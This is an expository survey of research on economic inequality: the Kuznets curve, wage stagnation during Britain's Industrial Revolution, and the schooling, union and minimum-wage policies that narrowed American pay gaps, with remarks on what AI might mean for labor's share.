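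The later rise is more disputed. Gerald Auten and David Splinter estimated that the top 1 per cent's share of income has grown much less since 1980 than Piketty and Saez thought, and has hardly changed after taxes and government transfers. The two sides disagree mostly about income that does not appear on tax returns, such as employer-provided health insurance and undeclared business profits. Their estimates depend heavily on how they divide this income between rich and poor households.

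Wealth records have similar problems. Between 1870 and 1970, Piketty's figures for the share of American wealth held by the top tenth are his figures for the top 1 per cent increased by a constant, so they cannot show whether the two groups' shares moved differently. *The history of inequality* puts the share of British wealth held by the top 1 per cent of households at 23 per cent in 2020. That figure includes £800 billion that the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, found was missing from official statistics. Comparing it with the 15 per cent often quoted for 1979 would exaggerate the increase if the older figure also missed hidden wealth.

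### Tests across many countries

Few countries have long records of inequality, so economists have also tested the Kuznets curve on large groups of countries. In the 1990s, Klaus Deininger and Lyn Squire at the World Bank assembled Gini coefficients for about a hundred countries. They followed individual countries over time and found little support for the curve. Comparing rich and poor countries at one moment can produce an upside-down U simply because many middle-income countries are in Latin America, where inequality has long been high for other reasons.

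Baymul and Sen studied how inequality after taxes and transfers varied with where people worked, using five-year averages for 48 countries from 1960 to 2012. They compared each country with itself at other times and removed shocks that hit all countries at once. More manufacturing was linked to lower inequality at every level of manufacturing employment in the sample. The pattern for services was more like Kuznets's curve, with inequality rising until services employed about 45 per cent of workers and falling beyond that. The likely reason is that a few well-paid jobs in banking and information technology appear alongside many badly paid ones in street trading and restaurants.

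This is good evidence about recent development, but it can't settle what happened in the first industrial countries, whose upswing, if they had one, was over long before 1960. The panel also contains few examples of the change Kuznets had in mind. In the countries that were still mostly agricultural, manufacturing employed only 4 per cent of workers in the 1960s and 1970s and about 6 per cent after 2000. Comparing a country with itself removes the influence of permanent features such as climate, but not of everything that changes along with employment. If a government broke up large estates while it was promoting factories, the estimated effect of the factories could include the effect of the land reform.

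### Growth, war or waves

If growth itself lowers inequality, as Kuznets thought, the fall should appear even in countries that avoided the wars and did little to redistribute income. Sweden is close to such a case. It stayed out of both world wars, yet its inequality fell as much as in countries that fought, and much of that fall came before the welfare state expanded. Bengtsson and colleagues credit better jobs in factories and offices, which replaced the worst-paid work on farms. They call this an accounting exercise that identifies which incomes changed, not a test of what caused the changes. Their explanation implies that employers had better jobs to offer, which might not be true if AI could replace nearly all human labor.

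Piketty emphasizes wars, the Depression and progressive taxes in explaining the fall in inequality. The historian Walter Scheidel argues that large falls have usually followed violent upheaval, such as mass warfare or revolution. The British evidence fits this argument well, because income from capital fell most and both world wars came during the decline. The German case shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a war. Bartels concludes that the First World War did not itself reduce inequality there, because top incomes rose while it lasted. Inequality fell after the defeat, amid a revolution, hyperinflation, large wage increases and a rise in the top tax rate from 5 to 60 per cent. All of these were arguably consequences of the war, and they came too close together for anyone to measure their effects separately.

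In France, domestic servants fell from 5 per cent of the labor force around the First World War to 1 per cent in the 1950s, while top income shares also fell. Piketty took the decline in servants to mean that the rich could no longer afford as many. Bengtsson and colleagues suggest that the disappearance of badly paid work itself helped to reduce inequality.

Branko Milanovic's idea of recurring Kuznets waves explains why inequality has risen again in several rich countries. In Germany, the top tenth received 40 per cent of income in both 1913 and 2013. But almost any series that goes up and down looks like a wave. Unless the theory specifies when the next turn will come, we can't use it to predict whether an increase in inequality will reverse in ten years or in eighty.

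Lindert and Williamson reject any fundamental law. They explain the American record by shifts in population growth, education, trade, financial regulation and labor-saving technology, which happened to favor poorer workers for much of the twentieth century. The Economic History Society's *Inequality dynamics in turbulent times* attributes changes in inequality in Germany and Britain mostly to politics and institutions. The interwar dictatorships are the best evidence for that view. The Nazis dissolved the unions and controlled wages, and hourly pay was lower in 1938 than in 1928 although profits had soared. Gómez León and Gabbuti (2025), in *Wars, Depression, and Fascism*, note that right-wing authoritarian regimes often departed from the period's general levelling.

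This looser account seems to fit the records best. Sweden became more equal without fighting, so war was not necessary. Industrial Germany grew quickly in the 1930s while its top incomes rose faster than the rest, so growth was not enough to reduce inequality. The journal version of Bartels's study, *Top Incomes in Germany* (2019), finds that throughout the German record, top income shares were higher whenever the capital share was higher. Economic growth, trade, unions and top tax rates had no such consistent relationship with top income shares. If AI raises the capital share, this relationship is the part of the German experience most likely to recur.

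### Conditions for countries industrializing now

Birdsall (2025), in *Global Headwinds to Kuznets' Low-Inequality Transformation*, argues that the world economy now makes it harder for developing countries to return to low inequality. Kuznets expected large fortunes to lose their advantage over time, but their owners can now move them abroad. Birdsall cites an estimate that 21 per cent of Latin America's financial wealth and 30 per cent of Africa's is held offshore. Tax avoidance by individuals and companies costs governments about 420 billion dollars a year, including 47 billion in developing countries.

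Kuznets also expected governments to spend more on poorer people. Many developing countries instead have to pay large debts, which become harder to manage when commodity prices and interest rates swing beyond their control. This leaves less money for rural schools, roads and clinics, so the gap between rural and urban pay persists. Climate damage and pandemics add to the costs. Workers could in principle narrow the income gap between countries by moving, much as farm workers once moved to cities, but voters in rich countries resist immigration.

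Birdsall adds that new industrializers may have to rely on services, because factories employ fewer people than they once did. Good service jobs usually require good reading skills. In India, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Egypt, fewer than half of women with four to six years of schooling could read a whole sentence. If only a small educated group can take the better jobs, growth will widen the gap between them and everyone else. This is consistent with what Baymul and Sen found in the early growth of services.

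Birdsall does not estimate how much each of these forces adds to inequality, and reports that inequality has declined modestly in many developing countries despite them. Birdsall also takes Kuznets to predict that inequality would return to its original level, but Kuznets predicted only that it would narrow. Still, regional differences suggest that a country's stage of industrialization explains only a small part of its inequality. Over about three decades, Brazil's Gini coefficient fell from about 0.60 to 0.53 and India's rose from about 0.30 to 0.35, which left a gap of about 0.18, more than twice the change in either country.

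## Wages and profits in industrial Britain, 1770 to 1913

Britain has records of wages, prices and output from the years when its factories were spreading, so economists can study how industrialization divided income between workers and owners there. As early as 1845, Friedrich Engels, who later wrote the *Communist Manifesto* with Karl Marx, argued that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners.

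The economic historian Robert Allen thinks Engels was broadly right about his own time. His paper *Engels’ pause* (2009) is named for the decades when wages lagged behind output per worker. From 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent, but the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Wages stagnated most in the thirty years after 1800.

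| Growth per year | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

The profit rate, a year's profit as a percentage of the capital invested, was about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century. It passed 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth and stayed near that level until the First World War. Capital's share of national income doubled to more than 40 per cent, while labor's share fell by ten percentage points or more and did not recover until about 1900. Like the other historians in this debate, Allen counts landowners' rent separately from the income of capital.

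Nobody recorded total profits at the time. Allen estimated them by subtracting wages and rents from national income, so if his wage estimates are too low, his profit estimates are too high. Surviving business records give his figures some support. Cotton firms earned 9 to 13 per cent a year in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Wool firms in the 1850s earned 12 to 16 per cent on all their capital, which implies more than 20 per cent on their buildings and machines.

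### Why wages lagged in Allen's model

In Lewis's model of surplus labor, wages also rise only after a long delay, but Allen doubts that the model fits Britain. Only 36 per cent of British workers were in farming in 1801, compared with 75 to 80 per cent in the countries Lewis had in mind, and British wages were already higher than almost anywhere else in Europe or Asia.

In Allen's model, new techniques work as if they multiplied the workforce. If a better machine lets one spinner do the work of two, the economy has in effect gained a spinner, and it needs more raw cotton, workshops and warehouses to make use of the extra work. Faster invention therefore raises the demand for capital.

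Britain could not easily substitute labor for capital. Allen put the elasticity of substitution between the two at about 0.2 in 1810, so firms would barely have changed their mix if labor had become more expensive. Much of the investment went into housing and other building in the growing towns, and each new urban job needed roughly the same amount of building. Most trades also had little choice of method. Weavers in England and India used similar looms in the 1760s, although English wages were much higher.

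A hypothetical economy with an elasticity of 0.2 and no landowners illustrates the effect on wages. Its workers start with 80 of every 100 coins.

| | Output | Wages | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Each worker can do 10 per cent more, with the same capital | 108 | 79 | 29 |
| Capital then grows by 10 per cent as well | 110 | 88 | 22 |

In the second row, capital has become scarce, so its owners receive more than the whole increase in output and wages fall slightly. If the elasticity had been 1, wages would have risen to 86 immediately. With an elasticity of 0.2, workers gain only when the amount of capital catches up with the new technique.

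Capital catches up because profits finance it. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing. Allen estimated that capitalists saved nearly 20 per cent of their profits and landlords about 14 per cent of their rents, and that 2.4 per cent of the capital stock wore out each year. At a profit rate of 10 per cent, capitalists' annual savings equalled about 2 per cent of the capital stock, which was less than the amount that wore out, so any growth depended on landlords' savings. At a profit rate of 20 per cent, capitalists' savings replaced the worn-out capital and added 1.5 per cent to the stock each year.

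National investment rose from about 6 per cent of income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. Allen concludes that rising inequality contributed to Britain's growth, because without higher profits there would have been too little saving to build the factories and towns. By the middle of the nineteenth century, capital was growing fast enough to keep pace with technology and population, and from then on wages rose with output.

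Allen chose the model's settings to match British output throughout and the division of income in 1770 and 1860. He had not built in the timing of the stagnation and recovery between those dates, but the model reproduced it. It matched the years from 1860 to 1913 reasonably well, though less closely than the earlier period, because by then Britain was importing much of its grain and sending capital and emigrants abroad.

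Allen also ran the model with parts of the history removed. When technical progress stayed at its pre-industrial rate, output per worker did not grow and inequality did not change. When the population stayed constant, wages rose along with output, without a pause. Marx had blamed low wages on labor-saving machinery, and the economist Thomas Malthus had blamed population growth. In Allen's model, the pause occurred only with both. But the two together did not make a pause inevitable, since both continued at much the same pace after 1860 and wages rose anyway.

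### Which prices to use

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and, separately, Acemoglu and Restrepo have used Allen's numbers to suggest that workers might again wait decades to benefit from a new technology, this time AI. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, checked the comparison against newer data and concluded that it was mistaken.

Some of the corrections are small. Allen's method should have put growth in output per worker from 1780 to 1840 at 39 per cent, not 46. The 12 per cent figure for wage growth came from an older series by Charles Feinstein, and Allen's own series gives 18 per cent. With these corrections, output per worker still grew more than wages, but the gap is smaller.

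A larger correction concerns the prices used to adjust wages. The consumption wage is pay divided by the cost of living, and it measures what workers can buy. The product wage is pay divided by the price of everything the country produces, and it measures what workers cost employers in output. The two can move very differently if workers make one thing and buy another. In this invented example, with prices in pence, a worker makes cloth and spends the whole wage on bread.

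| | Yards made | Price of a yard | Value of the cloth | Wage | Price of a loaf | Loaves the wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 12 | 120 | 72 | 6 | 12 |
| After | 15 | 10 | 150 | 90 | 7.5 | 12 |

Output per worker has risen by half, yet the worker can buy no more bread than before. The gains went to people who bought cloth and people who sold bread, not to the employer. The wage is 60 per cent of the value of the cloth in both rows, and measured in cloth it has also risen by half, from 6 yards to 9. Anyone who estimated labor's share from the consumption wage would wrongly conclude that it had fallen from 60 to 40 per cent.

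Britain's experience was a milder version of this. Machines made its cotton cloth much cheaper, and Britain exported a great deal of it. Between 1801 and 1840, the quantity of imports that a given quantity of British exports could buy fell by 44 per cent. Crafts used Allen's figures for money wages and calculated both kinds of real wage, setting each series to 100 in 1770. The table shows the results, rounded to whole numbers.

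| | Output per worker | Consumption wage | Product wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |

Labor's share was 55.8 per cent in 1800. By 1830, on the unrounded figures, output per worker had grown by 9.6 per cent, the product wage by 19.3 per cent and the consumption wage by 4.6 per cent. We estimate labor's share in 1830 by multiplying 55.8 by the ratio of the 1830 wage to the 1800 wage, then dividing by the same ratio for output per worker. The product wage is the right one for this purpose, and it gives 55.8 × 1.193 / 1.096, or 60.7 per cent. The consumption wage gives 55.8 × 1.046 / 1.096, or about 53 per cent.

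Crafts puts labor's share at 60.2 per cent in 1860, compared with 44.4 per cent in Allen's data. Crafts places any Engels' pause in the late eighteenth century, when labor's share fell from 61 per cent in 1770 to 55.8 per cent in 1800. Steam power mattered little to the national economy at the time. The share also fell by about five points in the 1850s, but from a high of 65.3 per cent.

In Crafts's figures, profits rose from 17.2 per cent of income in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860, while the share going to landowners' rents fell by nearly as much, from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent. Crafts describes this as a transfer from the old rich to the new rich. If so, it probably changed the gap between rich and poor much less than a transfer from wages to profits would have.

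Allen had anticipated part of this objection. He also calculated the shares in the money of the day, which requires no price index, and labor's share still fell, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. The dispute is therefore partly about the money value of British output, for which Allen used estimates by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole from the 1960s and Crafts used estimates that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015.

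Crafts seems to have the stronger case. Allen's own later estimates, based on social tables, put labor's share of income at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. A flat labor share would also make an elasticity as low as 0.2 less plausible, since Allen inferred that figure from changes in the shares between 1770 and 1860. Capital and labor may still have been poor substitutes in Britain, as most estimates suggest they were in other places and periods.

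However, the revision does not imply that workers were better off than Allen thought. In 1820, after fifty years of inventions, their pay bought only about 12 per cent more than in 1770. If AI made legal advice cheap while land and electricity became more expensive, wages might likewise keep up with output and still buy no more of what people need most.

### Disagreement over the wage records

Allen and Crafts both use Feinstein's money wages, but other historians have constructed series more favorable to workers. Consumption wages rose by 46.5 per cent from 1780 to 1840 in Gregory Clark's series and by 35 per cent in one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. Only Clark's series rises faster than output per worker.

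Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, found that the purchasing power of builders' pay had no trend before 1800. He disagrees with Feinstein and Allen about the period after that, mostly over prices. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, point out that Clark's and Feinstein's money wages are very similar, but that real wages rose from 1815 to 1851 by 51 per cent in Clark's series, 21 per cent in Feinstein's and 25 per cent in Allen's.

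Much of this difference comes from how the estimates treat bread. Feinstein assumed that working families spent about 30 per cent of their budget on bread and flour. Clark at first used 18.5 per cent, partly because he included a low figure from a political pamphlet of 1734. Allen checked both assumptions against the amount of wheat available. Clark's implied that people ate much less wheat than the country had, and Feinstein's implied that they ate more. Allen settled on 28.5 per cent. Clark later raised his figure to around 30 per cent, but he and Allen still use different bread prices.

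In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen combined what he considered the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's indices and got a result much closer to Feinstein's. He also found that his model of the pause worked almost as well with Clark's wages, which also stagnate for a time. Acemoglu and Johnson read even Clark's figures as showing that real wages across the economy hardly rose until well into the 1810s. In their reading of Feinstein's and Allen's figures, this lasted until the middle or late 1820s.

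*Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf 2018) estimates yearly incomes from 6,800 payments to men hired by the year, plus the value of the board and lodging that often came with the job. Historians usually multiply a laborer's daily wage by 250 instead, although nobody knows how many days people worked.

A comparison of yearly and daily pay suggests that the working year lengthened from fewer than 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. This assumes that men could move freely between yearly and daily work. If that is right, workers' yearly incomes rose more than their daily wages suggest, partly because they worked more days. Labor's share of income in this series falls from over 80 per cent in the late sixteenth century to below 60 per cent in early industrialization, then recovers to 65 per cent.

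Feinstein adjusted his figures for unemployment, the number of dependents and the cost of living in towns. With these adjustments, he found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s, according to the abstract in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

Slow wage growth may still have been a good result by the standards of the time. Britain's population grew by 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820, and Crafts cites estimates that the pre-industrial economy could support growth of only about 0.5 per cent a year without wages falling. On those estimates, the extra population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820 if the economy had remained pre-industrial.

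### The weavers and the spinners

Average wages can hold steady while one occupation collapses. The standard example is the handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home or in small workshops. Kishtainy describes how they did well when machines first made yarn cheap. Weaving was easy to learn and required little equipment, so thousands of people took it up. During a golden age from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

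According to Acemoglu and Johnson, the average weaver earned 240 old pence a week in 1806, about twice as much as a cotton factory worker. By 1820 the weaver's pay had fallen to 99 pence, while the factory worker's had hardly changed. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

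The handloom weavers were slow to leave the trade. Their number rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and was still 240,000 in 1831. Some of them disliked factory discipline, but there were also few other jobs. Spinning had already moved into factories, and in 1820 factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving, many of them women and children, whom owners could pay less. The number of handloom weavers fell only after 1831, to 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862.

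The timing suggests that the power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, was not the only cause. Pay began to fall around 1800, but Britain had just 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820, and the early ones worked little faster than a handloom. Competition from the many newcomers to the trade probably contributed. Power looms became far more productive in the 1820s, and Britain had at least 100,000 of them by 1833.

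The fall in weavers' pay hardly affected the national average wage. There were 164,000 weavers in 1801, about one in thirty of Britain's workers. If they had earned the average wage and then lost half of it, the national average would have fallen by less than 2 per cent. Even in the cotton industry, where average pay including the weavers' nearly halved between 1806 and 1820, factory workers' money wages were stable. Crafts accepts that mechanization devastated some workers, and considers this compatible with a steady labor share.

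Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that in 1770 hand spinning employed 8 per cent of the British population, about 700,000 people, nearly all of them women. Machines replaced them within a few decades. Acemoglu and Johnson repeat an older view that the growing cotton trade soon absorbed the displaced spinners, many of them as weavers.

Schneider, however, found that about a third of the 1,563 parishes that answered an official inquiry into poor relief in 1834 reported little or irregular work for women, and another 14 per cent reported none. He also found that almost all the places the traveler Arthur Young surveyed around 1770 had regular work for women then, but half of them had little or irregular work by 1834. Textile factories employed less than 1 per cent of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

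Parishes may have had reasons to emphasize hardship to an inquiry about poor relief, and no unemployment statistics exist to check their reports against. Still, this is strong evidence that the losses were large and lasted for decades. The losses do not appear in Clark's wages for builders or Humphries and Weisdorf's wages for men, because neither series includes women who lost their work altogether.

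### The case against the comparison with AI

The Economist argues that expensive food caused much of the hardship, which is one reason not to use this episode as a template for AI. *Should We Fear an AI-Induced Jobs Apocalypse* concludes more broadly that new technology has often disrupted labor markets without causing permanent mass unemployment. If Schneider is right, that is true but not very comforting, because unemployment that isn't permanent can still last sixty years.

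Allen considered food prices as an explanation for the pause in wage growth. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised them at the start of the nineteenth century, the Corn Laws kept them high until 1846, and American grain brought them down after 1870. He thought these events were secondary because his model reproduces the pause without them. But a model can fit the facts for the wrong reasons, and the gap that Crafts found between consumption and product wages is what we would expect if food became expensive relative to manufactured goods. Machines also contributed to that gap by making cloth cheap, however, so food prices alone do not explain it.

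Crafts rejects the template for a different reason. The new technology did little to raise productivity at first. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year in the sixty years after 1770. Steam engines added about 0.02 percentage points a year to that growth between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, almost a century after James Watt patented his engine. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts 2021) likewise describes a gradual acceleration. If AI raises productivity quickly, early industrial Britain is a poor guide to what will happen to labor's share, because productivity grew slowly there.

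The recovery is more reassuring, but it may be a poor guide too. Humphries and Weisdorf suggest that the recent fall in labor's share in countries such as the United States might be temporary, like earlier ones. Acemoglu and Johnson think wages rose after about 1850 because railways and heavy industry created new tasks for workers, who were also gaining votes and stronger unions. Allen thinks wages rose because capital had caught up. All of these explanations depend on owners having to hire people to produce more.

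The result of Allen's model depends entirely on this assumption. In the invented economy above, wages rise from 79 to 88 coins because capital grows while the number of workers stays the same, so each worker has more capital. If the owners could instead spend some of their 29 coins of profit on machines that did the workers' jobs, each investment would add to the supply of labor as well as capital, and owners could keep expanding production without having to raise wages. Ricardo saw this possibility in 1821, when he wrote in a private letter that if machinery could do all the work people did, there would be "no demand for labor".

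## Studies of the policies that narrowed inequality in the West

British workers gained votes and stronger unions in the same decades in which their wages caught up with output. Most Western countries made similar changes between the late nineteenth century and the middle of the twentieth, and they also built schools, set minimum wages and raised taxes on the rich. These changes came so close together that it is hard to tell from a country's overall record how much each one contributed. The best studies compare places, industries or years that a policy affected more with those it affected less. Most use American data, and American pay gaps narrowed fastest in the 1940s, when several of these policies were changing at once.

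### Schooling

In 1915, Americans with a college degree earned far more than those who had stopped at high school, who in turn earned far more than those who had left after eighth grade. Both gaps had shrunk sharply by 1950. In *The Race between Education and Technology*, Goldin and Katz (2007) attribute this mainly to the high school movement, the rapid spread of secondary schooling that began around 1910. Between 1915 and 1940, the supply of high school graduates grew about 5.5 per cent a year faster than the supply of workers who had not finished high school.

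In their account, new technology keeps raising employers' demand for educated workers while schools keep raising the supply, and relative pay depends on which grows faster. For college workers, the relationship is:

ln(college wage / other wage) = (1/σ) × [ln D − ln(college workers / other workers)]

Here D is an index of how much employers want college workers relative to others, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. Goldin and Katz estimated σ at 1.64, so 1/σ is 0.61, and a 10 per cent rise in the relative supply of college workers lowers their relative wage by about 6 per cent. The table applies the formula to an invented economy in which college workers at first earn 1.6 times as much as other workers.

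| College workers per 100 others | Relative demand for them | College wage as a multiple of other wages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | At its starting level | 1.60 |
| 40 | At its starting level | 1.05 |
| 40 | Doubled | 1.60 |
| 20 | Doubled | 2.44 |

The formula also works with growth rates, so the annual growth of the relative wage equals the growth of relative demand minus the growth of relative supply, all divided by σ. From 1980 to 2005, the relative supply of college workers grew by 2 per cent a year and their relative wage by 0.9 per cent, so relative demand must have grown by about 3.5 per cent a year. Relative supply had grown by 3.77 per cent a year between 1960 and 1980. If it had kept up that pace, with the same growth in demand, the relative wage of college workers would have fallen by about 0.2 per cent a year. Goldin and Katz therefore blame a slowdown in education, more than faster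 technological change, for the return of wide pay gaps after 1980.

The economist Paul Douglas, who observed the earlier narrowing in the 1920s, thought that office machines had made clerical work less skilled and that lower immigration had raised the pay of the less educated. Goldin and Katz found that white-collar pay fell almost as much in occupations that machines had barely changed, and that immigration mattered less than schooling. High schools may have narrowed pay gaps so much because employers then saw graduates as a distinct kind of worker. The elasticity of substitution between high school graduates and dropouts was about 2 before 1950 and much higher afterwards, so the same increase in graduates would have narrowed the pay gap less in later decades.

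The statistical evidence is weaker than the simple supply-and-demand formula suggests. The college wage series has only four data points before 1963, and the first comes from a census of Iowa alone. The formula also does not fit the 1940s. College workers' relative pay in 1949 was about 13 per cent lower than supply and demand implied, so the authors had to add a special term for that year. They attribute the gap to wartime wage policy, unions and temporary demand for production workers.

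*Specification Searching in the Race between Education and Technology* (Francis, 2026) tests the model by fitting it to one period and predicting another. A version fitted to 1963–1987 predicted a much higher college premium by 2005 than occurred. Goldin and Katz's preferred version, fitted to data up to 2005, predicted a surge over the next 18 years, but the premium hardly moved. That version fits the earlier data only because it lets demand grow by 1.5 per cent a year until 1959, by 4.4 per cent until 1992 and by 3 per cent after that, although Goldin and Katz argue more broadly that demand grew steadily and changes in supply drove changes in the premium. Francis calculates that relative supply explains about 15 per cent of the variation in the premium, and the changing trends in demand about 80 per cent.

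Francis also found no significant link between yearly changes in supply and yearly changes in the premium. But the stock of graduates changes slowly, so an effect that takes decades could easily disappear in annual data. The failed predictions are harder to dismiss, and Katz, in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, a set of slides from 2025, accepts that the model needs "tweaks" for this century. Rising returns to education explain 75 per cent of the growth in American wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but only 33 per cent from 2000 to 2023.

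Several recent studies look to the demand for graduates to explain why the college wage premium stopped rising. The Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium?* notes that the supply of graduates grew at a similar pace in the 1980s, when the premium was rising, and in the 2010s, when it was flat. It suggests that employers had found it easier to substitute high school graduates for college graduates. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, propose that employers need educated workers to use a technology while it is new and fewer of them as it ages. Invention sped up in the 1970s and slowed in the 2000s. In their model, that burst raises the college premium by 32 per cent, and the rise starts to reverse in the 2010s.

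The college wage premium has since fallen further. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín estimate that it dropped from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). These logarithmic figures mean that college graduates earned about 87 per cent more than high school graduates in 2022 and 78 per cent more in 2026. The three economists infer the first sustained fall in relative demand for college workers in a series that begins in 1914. They link 28 per cent of the drop to occupations exposed to AI, without claiming that AI caused it, and the blog's author doubts that it did. A premium can therefore shrink because graduates do worse, which is a different kind of equality from the one the high schools produced.

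In the high school era, the pay gap narrowed because each pupil who stayed in school meant one fewer person competing for unskilled work. This raised unskilled pay only because employers still wanted unskilled workers. The gap also narrowed slowly, since a new school changes the workforce only as its pupils replace older workers.

### Unions

American unions grew quickly as inequality fell, and shrank as it rose again. Until recently, economists could not examine the first half of that pattern closely, because the government's main household survey did not ask about union membership until 1973. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, used old opinion polls instead. Since 1937, Gallup had often asked people whether anyone in their household belonged to a union. Together with some smaller surveys, the Gallup polls provided about 980,000 responses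 from more than 500 surveys between 1936 and 1986.

The early polls missed many Black southerners because George Gallup wanted to sample voters, and southern states had largely barred Black people from voting. Interviewers also preferred to work in pleasant neighborhoods. Farber and colleagues weighted the responses to match the census and checked them against official unemployment figures, which moved in much the same way.

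Between 11 and 15 per cent of households had a union member in the late 1930s. The share roughly doubled during the Second World War and peaked in the early 1950s. Union households were then much less educated than others and more likely to be non-white. Throughout the nine decades the study covers, union households had incomes 10 to 20 per cent higher than similar non-union households, and the advantage was greater for people with less schooling. Unions thus recruited people near the bottom of the income distribution and raised their incomes.

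The authors estimated in three ways how much of the fall in the Gini coefficient between 1936 and 1968 the growth of unions explains.

| Comparison | Share of the fall explained | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Union households with similar non-union households | 24% | Leaves out any effect of unions on non-members' pay |
| Years of high and low membership, nationally | 35% | May credit unions with other things that changed at the same time |
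| States with each other, year by year | 14–17% | Local conditions may have raised both membership and equality |

They regard the national estimate as an upper bound. It also implies that a ten-percentage-point increase in union membership was associated with an increase of more than four points in labor's share of national income. If so, unions shifted some income from owners to workers, as well as making pay more equal among workers.

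None of these comparisons shows that unions caused inequality to fall, so Farber and colleagues studied two federal policies. The Wagner Act of 1935, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1937, gave workers a legal right to organize. During World War II, the National War Labor Board encouraged unions in firms with defense contracts. Both policies affected some states more than others because of their existing industries. The more affected states gained union members and became more equal, and neither change reversed. Outside those years, union membership and inequality in these states showed no unusual changes. Military orders during the Korean War, which came without official support for unions, raised neither membership nor equality, which makes it unlikely that war production alone explains the result. This is the strongest evidence that unions reduced inequality, although Farber and colleagues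 limit their conclusion to the institutions of the time.

However, economists have compared workplaces where a union narrowly won an election in recent decades with ones where it narrowly lost, and found little effect on wages. Farber and colleagues reply that most union members work in places where the union won easily, probably because workers there had more to gain. Their explanation is plausible, but it suggests that a law making it slightly easier to organize today would raise pay less than the Wagner Act did.

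The unions also succeeded because of employers' circumstances. A strike is a threat only if stopping work would cost the firm more than raising wages, and wartime factories with full order books would have lost a great deal by stopping.

### Wage controls and minimum wages

In 1940, an American man at the 90th percentile of pay earned about 4.3 times as much as one at the 10th, but by 1950 the ratio had fallen to about 2.9. Goldin and Margo (1992), in *The Great Compression*, found that pay differences narrowed between occupations, education levels, and newer and more experienced workers, and also among men alike in all three respects. The overall gap did not return to its 1940 width until the late 1980s.

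In an earlier version of the study, Goldin and Margo (1991) found evidence that the narrowing of pay in the 1940s did more than reverse an unusual rise in inequality during the Depression. They attribute the narrowing partly to the War Labor Board, which had to approve wage increases, but more to rising demand for unskilled workers while the number of educated workers was growing fast.

Overall pay in the United States stayed much more equal for three decades after the National War Labor Board closed in 1945, which suggests that the board's wage controls were not the main cause of the narrowing. Part of the narrowing did reverse in the 1950s, when the college premium rebounded from its unusually low level in 1949. The controls may have helped the new pay scales become established, but this is difficult to test because they covered nearly the whole economy and left no similar group of workers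 for comparison. The board also supported unions, so some of what Goldin and Margo attribute to the board may be the same effect that Farber and colleagues attribute to unions. *Top Earners and the Great Compression* (2024) still treats both the causes and the pace of the narrowing as open questions.

Minimum wages offer cleaner comparisons. The first federal minimum, in 1938, left out many industries. A 1966 law extended it to farms, restaurants, nursing homes and other services, which together employed nearly a third of Black workers. In *Minimum Wages and Racial Inequality*, Derenoncourt and Montialoux digitized more than 1,000 official tables of hourly pay and compared the newly covered industries with others, before and after the change. In an invented example, if pay rose by 20 per cent in restaurants and by 12 per cent in factories already covered, the method would attribute 8 percentage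 points of the restaurants' increase to the law. This assumes that pay in the two industries would have grown equally fast without the law.

Earnings in the newly covered industries rose sharply, and by nearly twice as much for Black workers as for white workers. *Minimum Wages and Racial Inequality*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports no significant fall in employment. According to a brief by O-Lab, a research group at Berkeley, the minimum wage extension explains more than 20 per cent of the narrowing of the racial earnings gap in the civil rights era, about as much as school desegregation.

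The same law extended the minimum wage to 9.1 million more workers. Bailey, Juster and Stuart (2020), in *The Economic Impact of a High National Minimum Wage*, compared regions where the new minimum was high relative to usual pay with regions where it was lower. Where it was relatively high, wages rose sharply and total employment fell only modestly, but job losses were significantly larger among African Americans. This weakens the case that the law reduced racial inequality, because average pay figures leave out workers who lost their jobs. Neumark (2026) argues more broadly that most credible studies find that minimum wages reduce low-skilled employment.

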